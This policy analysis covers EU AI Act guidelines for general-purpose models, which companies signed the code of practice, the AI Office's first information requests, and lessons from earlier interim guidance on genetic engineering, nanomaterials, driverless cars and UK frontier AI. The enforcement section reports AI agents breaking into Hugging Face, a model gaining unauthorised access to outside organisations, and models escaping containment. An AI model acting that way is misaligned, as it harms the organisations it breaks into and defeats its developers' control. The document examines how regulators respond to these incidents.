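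The gap analysis gives the code influence over companies that rejected it. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, infers from those requests that the Office expects a provider to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". This is an informed reading, since Mätzler's firm represents providers in the EU, but the test it describes is stricter than the Act's. The Act requires a provider that has not signed the code to meet its legal duties by adequate means, which need not match the code chapter by chapter. If officials use the code as a checklist for every provider, it will be close to binding in practice.

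When the Commission published the guidelines, Article 56 allowed it to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". The Commission instead issued an opinion on the code's adequacy, which left companies free to refuse the code.

### Who is covered

The Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality". Because this is hard to measure, the guidelines usually count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, basic arithmetic steps in a computer) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Act itself presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk.

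The lower figure is roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. The guidelines' eight reference models had between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and used between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, according to the news site PPC Land. The Commission had consulted on a lower threshold, but raised it after deciding that the smaller examples were research models from non-commercial groups. Even so, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the new threshold and another 126 that might be, The Stack reported.

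Training compute alone doesn't always determine whether a model is general-purpose. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while a smaller model could be if it is unusually versatile.

The calculation is harder for a company that modifies someone else's model. The guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it must use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

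Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a software company uses another 5 × 10²⁴ to adapt it for legal work. The threshold is a third of the original compute, or 2 × 10²⁵, so the software company is well below it and has no duties as a provider. But if the developer keeps its figure secret, the threshold falls to a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and the same modification puts the software company above it. The table adds cases in which the original model is smaller or the modification larger.

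| Original model | Does the modifier know the original figure? | Threshold (FLOP) | Modification (FLOP) | Is the modifier a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁵, systemic risk | Yes | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 6 × 10²⁵, systemic risk | Yes | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes, with systemic risk |
| 6 × 10²⁵, systemic risk | No | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁴ | Yes, with systemic risk |
| 9 × 10²⁴, no systemic risk | Yes | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ | No |
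| 9 × 10²⁴, no systemic risk | No | 3.3 × 10²² | 10²³ | Yes |

In the last two rows, not knowing the original figure makes the threshold 90 times lower. A company that crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties, but it only has to document what it changed. A careful company would therefore ask for the original figure before starting work, or have the developer promise it in the contract.

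Even a known figure is only approximate, because the guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30 percent. If the estimate is 6 × 10²⁵, the true figure could be anywhere from 4.2 to 7.8 × 10²⁵, which puts the one-third threshold between 1.4 and 2.6 × 10²⁵. A company planning to use 2 × 10²⁵ could not be sure whether it would exceed the threshold.

Few companies that modify models need to worry yet about becoming providers, since most modifications take far less than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed that third. The Commission's guidelines are less reassuring, because they treat the third as only an "indicative criterion". The real test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, abilities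 or systemic risk. Stripping the safeguards from a downloadable model takes very little computing. Someone who did so would not become a provider under the FAQ, but the AI Office could argue from the guidelines that the change in risk made them one.

The Commission has promised to base its enforcement on the guidelines, but it acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission may also amend or withdraw the guidelines when technology or the market changes. A modifier that stays under the threshold can predict fairly well how officials will treat it today, but it can't know whether judges would use the same threshold.

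### Who signed and why Meta refused

By 1 August 2025 the Commission listed 26 signatories to the code. Lawfare names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among them, and IBM and Microsoft also signed. Google signed the code but warned that it and the Act could slow AI development in Europe. It was particularly concerned about copyright, slow approvals and trade secrets.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright provisions an over-reach and considered other parts of the code harmful to innovation. Under the guidelines, a company that opts out of a chapter loses the code's help in showing compliance with the matching duties, so xAI must prove in some other way that it meets the rules on copyright and documentation. Partial signing can still make sense for a company that wants help with the vaguest duties, which are the ones on safety.

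Meta rejected the whole code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said on 18 July 2025 that the code introduced "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Commission replied that signing was voluntary, but that companies that did not sign would have to show compliance by other means and might face more scrutiny.

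The Commission's reply didn't answer Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty, and the code is unclear in places. In October 2026, fifteen months after the code appeared, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to read Commitment 8. That commitment asks providers to divide responsibility for systemic risk among their staff, give those people enough resources and promote a "healthy risk culture". The report interprets these phrases much as a lawyer would interpret a statute, from their wording, context and purpose, and adds a detailed checklist for dividing responsibility. A company has reason to wonder what it is promising when it signs a voluntary document that needs this much interpretation.

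Commitment 8 also shows what Meta may have meant by measures beyond the Act. Article 55 does not mention risk culture or the division of responsibility inside a company. The Commission can reasonably answer that a company is unlikely to reduce systemic risk if none of its managers is responsible for doing so. But a signatory that prefers to organise itself differently has to explain why it departed from a measure the Act does not mention.

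Refusing to sign did not give Meta more certainty, however. It still has to satisfy Article 55, which is shorter and vaguer than the code, and the Commission expects it to compare its measures with the code anyway. Meta did keep the freedom to argue for its own methods, and it avoided making a public promise that others could quote against it.

The guidelines came out on the day of Kaplan's announcement and created a separate problem for Meta. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they carry systemic risk. Under the Commission's interpretation, a licence is not open-source if it requires further permission once a product has a certain number of users. Meta's licence for its Llama models required this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Even if Meta thinks the interpretation is wrong, it would be taking a risk by claiming the exemption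 before a court had agreed with it.

### The AI Office's first requests

When enforcement began, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, claimed that the Act "gives innovators legal certainty", according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. Three weeks later, on 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler. He called its approach until then "very cooperative".

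The requests covered security, including how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. They also covered how much access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor a model's use after release, Virkkunen told Euractiv. Separately, the Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright. These companies had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions. A company that ignores a formal request can expect another, and then a fine if it still does not reply.

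Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but she said some providers had received no request about security because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Good relations with the Office thus seem to spare a company some formal questions, although signing the code may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that. In May, Lawfare had suggested asking every signatory to show how it was keeping its commitments, which would have revealed gaps early, but the Office chose to be more selective.

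By October the Office was questioning two of the best-known signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays a Euronews report. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* later confirmed the requests. The Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

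Signing therefore does not protect a company from formal questions after a serious incident. It may still help in ordinary supervision, which this case does not test, because any regulator would have questioned companies whose agents had broken into other people's systems. Comparing Meta with a signatory of similar size that had no such incident would be a better test, but the Commission has not published enough information for that comparison.

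The inquiry could also test the guidelines. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market, and the lawyers in Constantin's account think this puts testing outside the Office's powers.

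The Commission has several possible replies. Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its use. Under the guidelines, the duty to report serious incidents covers cyberattacks related to a model and cases in which a model copies itself out of the company's control. The guidelines also treat a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service. That could cover an unreleased model that writes code for a developer's products, but it applies less clearly to a model that is still being tested.

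*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack was Sol, the company's flagship. If customers could already use Sol, the research exemption is a weak defence for that model, even though the attack happened during a test. The exemption is a stronger defence for a model that OpenAI had not released. Both companies can tell from the guidelines roughly how the Commission will argue, but the text of the Act partly supports each side, and judges may have to decide.

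The Office has few people to do this work. According to Stan, the unit responsible for the new powers has 36 staff. A report by the group Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Lawfare compares the Office's position with the Commission's early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. The Commission opened cases against large platforms within months, but none led to a fine in the first year. Providers can probably expect a similar pace under the AI Act.

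An investigation can also give a provider more certainty than signing the code does. Under Article 93, a provider may promise specific measures to address a systemic risk. The Commission can make those promises legally binding and, in return, declare that it has no further grounds for action, a formal assurance that signing the code does not provide. It uses a similar procedure in competition cases. The public can judge whether the promises were worth accepting only if the Commission publishes them in enough detail.

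### When guidance missed its date

The European Commission was late with its guidance on the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. These rules cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and most of them were to apply from 2 August 2026. The rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, were to follow a year later. Article 6 required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of which systems count as high-risk. It missed that date and still listed the guidelines as a draft on 30 July.

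The guidelines matter because the Act makes exceptions. For example, a system on its list of high-risk uses can be exempt from the rules if it performs only a "narrow procedural task", but not if it profiles people. Software that checks whether job applications include the required documents would probably be exempt, while software that ranks applicants by predicted performance would not. Software that picks out relevant skills for a recruiter to read is somewhere in between. In early 2026, a company with such a product had to decide whether to spend money on risk management, documentation and human oversight without the examples that were supposed to help.

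The EU's Digital Omnibus then moved the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028. Companies had known for months that the Commission wanted a delay, but the amendment came less than four weeks before the original deadline. Companies that had prepared on time had spent the money up to sixteen months early and may have to redo some of the work once the guidelines are final, while those that had gambled on a postponement lost nothing. Colorado's legislature produced much the same result when it replaced the state's AI Act.

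The delay had other causes besides the missing guidelines. The Commission had originally tied its proposal to the readiness of harmonised standards, as Lawfare noted, and many governments were behind. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be the single contact point for enforcement, although the deadline was August 2025, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Industry had also lobbied for more time. Still, the late guidance made postponement easier to justify, because fining companies under rules the Commission had not finished explaining would have looked unfair.

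People who apply for jobs or loans are among those who lose out, because they have to wait another sixteen months for the Act's protections. However, EU law on discrimination and data protection already applies to some of the same harms.

The EU let some rules take effect on schedule without finished guidance. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are machines, and companies have had to label deepfakes. Three days before that date, the European Commission still listed its guidelines on these duties as a draft. Companies did have a finished code of practice on marking AI-generated content, which more than 180 organisations had signed. 高 reports that systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. The rules for general-purpose models had also started on time a year earlier, with a late code and a year's grace before enforcement.

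So a short grace period can make up for guidance that is a few weeks or months late, without rewarding companies that did nothing. For the high-risk rules, the EU chose a long postponement with new fixed dates that apply whether or not the guidelines are ready. If the Commission is late again in 2027, companies will have good reason to wait for another postponement, having already seen one.

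## How interim guidance ended in other fields and in Britain

Guidance for frontier AI is too new to have a settled outcome, but officials have published voluntary rules for unfamiliar technologies before. Their guidance on genetic engineering, nanomaterials and driverless cars is old enough that we can see what replaced it and how the first people to follow it fared. Britain has had voluntary guidance for frontier AI since 2023, and the law promised in 2024 is still pending.

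### Genetic engineering after 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying a gene from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone the most worrying experiments. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on precautions, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of American medical research, issued guidelines based on their work.

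The guidelines banned a few experiments and sorted the rest by risk. The riskiest permitted work needed a "P4" laboratory, a sealed facility like those military scientists used for dangerous germs. Some experiments also needed a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

NIH could withdraw grants, but it was not a regulator and could not fine anyone. From 1978 it applied the guidelines to all recombinant DNA research at any institution that took NIH money for such work, including experiments that others funded. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without his university's permission, and lost federal grants as a result. A company that took no NIH money faced no comparable penalty. In 1980 NIH invited companies to submit their plans voluntarily and offered to keep trade secrets confidential.

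The guidelines worked unevenly in the race to make human insulin. A Harvard team under Walter Gilbert wanted to copy the human insulin gene into bacteria, which required P4 containment, so in September 1978 the scientists took their materials to Porton Down, a British military laboratory. Their experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated it. That same month Genentech, a young Californian company, and its academic partners announced that they had made human insulin in bacteria. They had built the genes chemically, so the strict rules for human DNA did not apply. The guidelines delayed Gilbert's team, but they didn't cause the contamination, and Genentech's method might have succeeded first anyway.

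Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have closed the gap between public and private laboratories. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission to regulate the work, while Representative Paul Rogers proposed extending the NIH guidelines to everyone. All the bills failed. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and new evidence suggested that the laboratory bacteria were less dangerous than many had feared. The guidelines probably also helped defeat the bills, because members of Congress could believe that someone was already dealing with the problem.

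Some local governments did legislate. In February 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made the NIH guidelines compulsory for every laboratory in the city and added its own requirements.

NIH began loosening the guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most laboratory experiments by the early 1980s. Universities that had built expensive high-containment laboratories then needed them much less. In 1986 the White House divided responsibility for the products of genetic engineering among agencies that already had statutes to enforce. But no law replaced the guidelines for laboratory research, and NIH was still updating them in 2024.

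Following the NIH process did not protect scientists from a lawsuit over the agency's own mistake. In 1983 NIH approved a University of California plan to spray potato plants with bacteria modified to reduce frost damage. Campaigners sued, and in May 1984 a federal judge stopped the field trial because NIH had not properly studied its effects on the environment. An appeals court agreed the next year. The university did not spray its potatoes until April 1987, nearly three years after the judge stopped the trial.

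### Nanomaterials in Washington and London

Nanomaterials are made of particles typically less than 100 billionths of a metre across. A familiar chemical can behave differently at that size, which makes it useful and may also make it harmful. In the mid-2000s, regulators didn't know which nanomaterials companies were making or how much they had tested them.

Britain's environment department, Defra, first asked companies and universities to send in whatever data they had through a voluntary scheme that ran from September 2006 to September 2008. The scheme received 13 submissions. In November 2008 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which advised the government, recommended making the reports compulsory.

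In the United States, the EPA started a similar programme in January 2008. The agency had just decided that a nanoscale version of a chemical already on the market did not count as a new chemical, so companies did not have to notify it before making one. The voluntary programme was supposed to fill that gap. It had a basic part, in which companies handed over existing information, and an in-depth part, in which they helped produce new test data.

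By December 2008, 29 companies and trade associations had reported on 123 nanomaterials, and four companies had agreed to take part in the in-depth programme. The EPA estimated in an interim report the next month that companies had not reported about 90 percent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market. Many of the reports it received lacked data on hazards or human exposure. It concluded from the in-depth programme that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily.

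The missing 90 percent probably differed systematically from the rest. A company that has tested its product and found no problem risks little by reporting, while one that has run no tests, or has had bad results, has good reason not to report. So the EPA may have learned least about untested materials and those with bad test results, where it needed information most.

The EPA proposed a compulsory rule in 2015 and issued it in January 2017. From August 2017, nine and a half years after the voluntary programme began, companies had a year to report existing nanomaterials and had to report new ones before making them. The rule relied on a power to demand information that Congress had given the agency in 1976. The EPA could have used that power from the start, but it would first have had to define a nanomaterial, which was one of the things it hoped to learn from volunteers.

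Britain never made its scheme compulsory. The EU changed its chemicals law to require specific data on nanomaterials from January 2020, and Britain kept those requirements when it left the EU. France's experience suggests that compulsion can increase reporting. Its compulsory register received more than 3,000 declarations in 2013, its first year. That figure isn't directly comparable with Defra's 13, because French distributors as well as manufacturers had to declare the same materials, but that overlap alone can't explain such a large gap.

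Companies that volunteered gained little. At best they saved some paperwork when the compulsory rules arrived, and they may have influenced the questions. Those that ignored the schemes faced no penalty and had years longer before they had to disclose anything.

### Driverless cars from 2016 to 2021

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order carmakers to recall dangerous vehicles, but it does not approve new models before sale. In its September 2016 guidance on driverless cars, it asked developers to send it a letter covering 15 safety topics. A year later, under President Trump, it cut the list to 12 topics and invited developers to publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment" instead. The new guidance had "no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism", and NHTSA told companies they did not need to delay testing to write an assessment.

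Uber had not published a self-assessment when its test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The company had moved its cars to Arizona after California cancelled their registrations in December 2016 because Uber refused to apply for the state's testing permit. California's binding rules had therefore pushed the testing to a state where little more than federal guidance applied. Uber published its first self-assessment in November 2018.

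The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, finished its inquiry in November 2019. By then, 16 of the more than 80 companies testing self-driving cars had published self-assessments. Some were detailed, while others read like marketing brochures, and NHTSA did not evaluate any of them. The Board recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and check whether each company's plan was good enough. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in 2017 that would have required safety assessments, but the Senate never voted on it.

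In June 2021, under President Biden, NHTSA changed approach and ordered 108 companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, the most serious within a day. The order relied on NHTSA's existing power to investigate safety defects, so it didn't require a new law from Congress. A company that failed to report could be fined almost $23,000 a day, up to a total of about $115 million.

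The first ten months of reports included 130 crashes involving automated driving systems and 392 involving driver assistance. NHTSA warned against using these figures to rank companies, because it did not know how many miles each company's cars had driven. The reports still gave the public its first national count of these crashes.

Officials could also enforce the order. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise's early reports left out the dragging. The company paid NHTSA $1.5 million in 2024 and later admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report, for which it paid another $500,000. A misleading omission from a voluntary self-assessment would have been much harder to punish.

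NHTSA loosened the compulsory reporting requirement in June 2025, during Trump's second term. It gave companies more time to report and no longer required them to report many minor crashes. A binding order made under existing powers is harder to ignore than guidance, but a new administration can still weaken it without asking Congress.

Companies that published assessments early got no legal credit under the 2021 order, which imposed the same duties on everyone. But the assessments had cost them little, since they could largely describe what they were already doing. Other road users bore the main losses from the five-year interim, because nobody outside the companies had the information to notice a bad safety record early.

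### Britain's delayed law

The British government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* in 2023, a few days before it hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. It had asked developers to publish their safety policies, and the paper was meant to help readers judge those policies. The government called the paper a "potential menu" of nine processes, six of which covered the same topics as the White House commitments of July 2023.

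The paper was more demanding about risk thresholds, recommending that they be specific enough for several observers with the same information to agree on whether a model had crossed one. Most companies' policies still fell well short of that when SaferAI scored them two years later.

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In that month's King's Speech, which set out its legislative plans, the new government committed to seeking suitable legislation. Ministers then postponed the bill more than once, reportedly in part to align with the Trump administration.

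For much of autumn 2026 it seemed the government might revive it. A spokesperson said in September that ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). A week later the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to a parliamentary committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

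On 6 December, Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected both a frontier AI law and a legal duty to have models independently tested before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). More than two years after the King's Speech, the government has not introduced the bill. It hopes instead to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies (Business Quarter, 2026, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*). Prime Minister Andy Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections before those talks finish.

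Reynolds mainly argued that developers might respond to a British law by keeping their best models out of Britain. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI found companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. These figures only partly support Smith's warning against regulation. Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must explain its 7 percent, and the EU's figure is only four points higher despite the AI Act. A British law could still have a larger effect than the AI Act, because compulsory independent testing before release would go further than the Act does and companies would give up a smaller market by avoiding Britain. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament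 can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Citing a report in the *Guardian*, Constantin says officials also worry that companies might stop giving the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. The companies grant this access voluntarily, so the government depends on their goodwill, whereas the drug companies Parrillo describes followed guidance because they needed the regulator's goodwill. The success of Britain's voluntary arrangement has become an argument against replacing it with a law.

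The arrangement needs constant attention. In October Narayan told Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) that ministers had spent weeks working with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" to models before release. They succeeded, and the Institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among others. But in November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action by a company when the Institute thinks a model is more dangerous than the company does. The committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to stop a release, and recommended a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

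Developers may face some binding rules through a different bill. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy and health. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them. Smith reads it as a much broader power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. On this reading, a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company used its model. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and developers won't know how the power works until ministers write the detailed regulations. If Smith is right, the power also seems to conflict with Reynolds's claim that no single country could pass such a law.

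### Guidance from British regulators

British regulators with statutes of their own can offer more certainty, but mostly to companies that use AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks, insurers and investment firms, has chosen to apply its existing rules to AI rather than write new ones. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA for waiting to see what happens. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on what senior managers must do to avoid personal responsibility for harm. The same month, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said in a report on AI agents that organisations remain responsible for how the agents they use handle personal data.

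FCA guidance gives firms a protection that the 2023 frontier AI paper lacks. Under its published enforcement policy, the FCA will not take action against a firm for conduct that it considers to be in line with guidance in force at the time. A bank that follows clear FCA guidance on AI is therefore well protected if the FCA later changes its mind. It is less protected against claims by its customers, because the guidance does not bind the courts. These protections do not extend to the developer that supplied the model.

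The Treasury Committee also urged the Treasury to use its power to designate AI and cloud providers as critical to the financial system by the end of 2026. Designation puts the services a company provides to financial firms under the regulators' supervision. It would create binding duties for a developer without a frontier AI statute, but only where the developer's failure could threaten the financial system.

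### The Dumfries House Principles

Two days before Reynolds spoke, Britain gained another voluntary document, the Dumfries House Principles on AI. King Charles had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and confidential discussions since then had produced the ten principles. They include human accountability, "prudence at the frontier" and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. The aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", according to *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), an announcement from the Ditchley Foundation, the charity that ran the discussions.

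It isn't clear who has promised to follow them. Relying on the BBC, LaCasse lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Ditchley Foundation names participants from most of the same companies but does not mention signatures. Whether a company signed or only took part would matter to anyone who later tried to hold it to a promise. British consumer law forbids misleading claims, but a claimant would struggle to prove that a company had failed to be prudent.

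The principles are weaker in this respect than the White House's Joint Commitment, whose signatories now have deadlines. LaCasse reports that they must set up safety teams and outside evaluations by 31 December, and internal controls and review committees by 31 January 2027, although nobody has announced a penalty for missing either date.

The principles give developers almost no guidance on what to do, because they don't specify a test, a threshold or an official to consult. Any value they have is political. Competing companies have discussed shared limits with governments and outside experts, which might make it slightly easier to agree on something firmer at the G20.

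### The cases compared

| Case | Length of the interim | Who took part | What followed | Early followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, US | From 1976, with no statute for laboratory research | Laboratories with NIH funding had to; companies could choose | Looser guidelines; existing statutes covered products | Avoided a strict law, but lost time and money |
| Nanomaterials, US | 2008 to 2017 | 29 companies and trade associations by December 2008 | Compulsory reporting under a 1976 statute | Little gain; others delayed disclosure for years |
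| Nanomaterials, Britain | 2006 to 2008, then a gap until 2020 | 13 submissions | EU rules, which Britain kept | Little gain |
| Driverless cars, US | 2016 to 2021 | 16 self-assessments by November 2019 | Compulsory crash reports under existing law | Low cost and no legal credit |
| Frontier AI, Britain | Since October 2023 | Leading developers, by agreement | No frontier AI bill as of 7 December 2026 | Good relations with officials, but no legal protection |

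The voluntary schemes for nanomaterials and driverless cars ended in compulsory reporting because the American agencies already had the power to demand information. They could request it first and require it later. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have no such power, so disappointing results from a voluntary scheme would not by themselves lead to anything stronger. Neither government funds most frontier AI research, so neither can apply the pressure that NIH could through its funding.

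These cases show that guidance does not always turn into law, since the NIH guidelines outlasted every bill meant to replace them. They also show that a government cannot assume companies will voluntarily tell it what it needs to know. Two governments asked companies for information about nanomaterials at about the same time and both got very little, so it is less likely that one badly designed form was to blame.

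Four technologies are far too few to estimate how often interim guidance succeeds, and they are not a random sample. They are well known partly because something went wrong or a striking change followed. A voluntary scheme that worked for a few years and then became unnecessary would attract fewer historians. A better study would list every voluntary programme for new technologies that a group of agencies started over, say, thirty years, and follow each one to its end.

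The cases also can't show what would have happened without the guidance. If NIH had done nothing, Congress might have regulated genetic engineering in 1977, or it might have lost interest once the science looked less alarming. Recombinant DNA research turned out to be safer than its inventors had feared, so the loose arrangements for private laboratories were never severely tested. Frontier AI, by contrast, has already led to break-ins at other organisations while the guidance is still voluntary.
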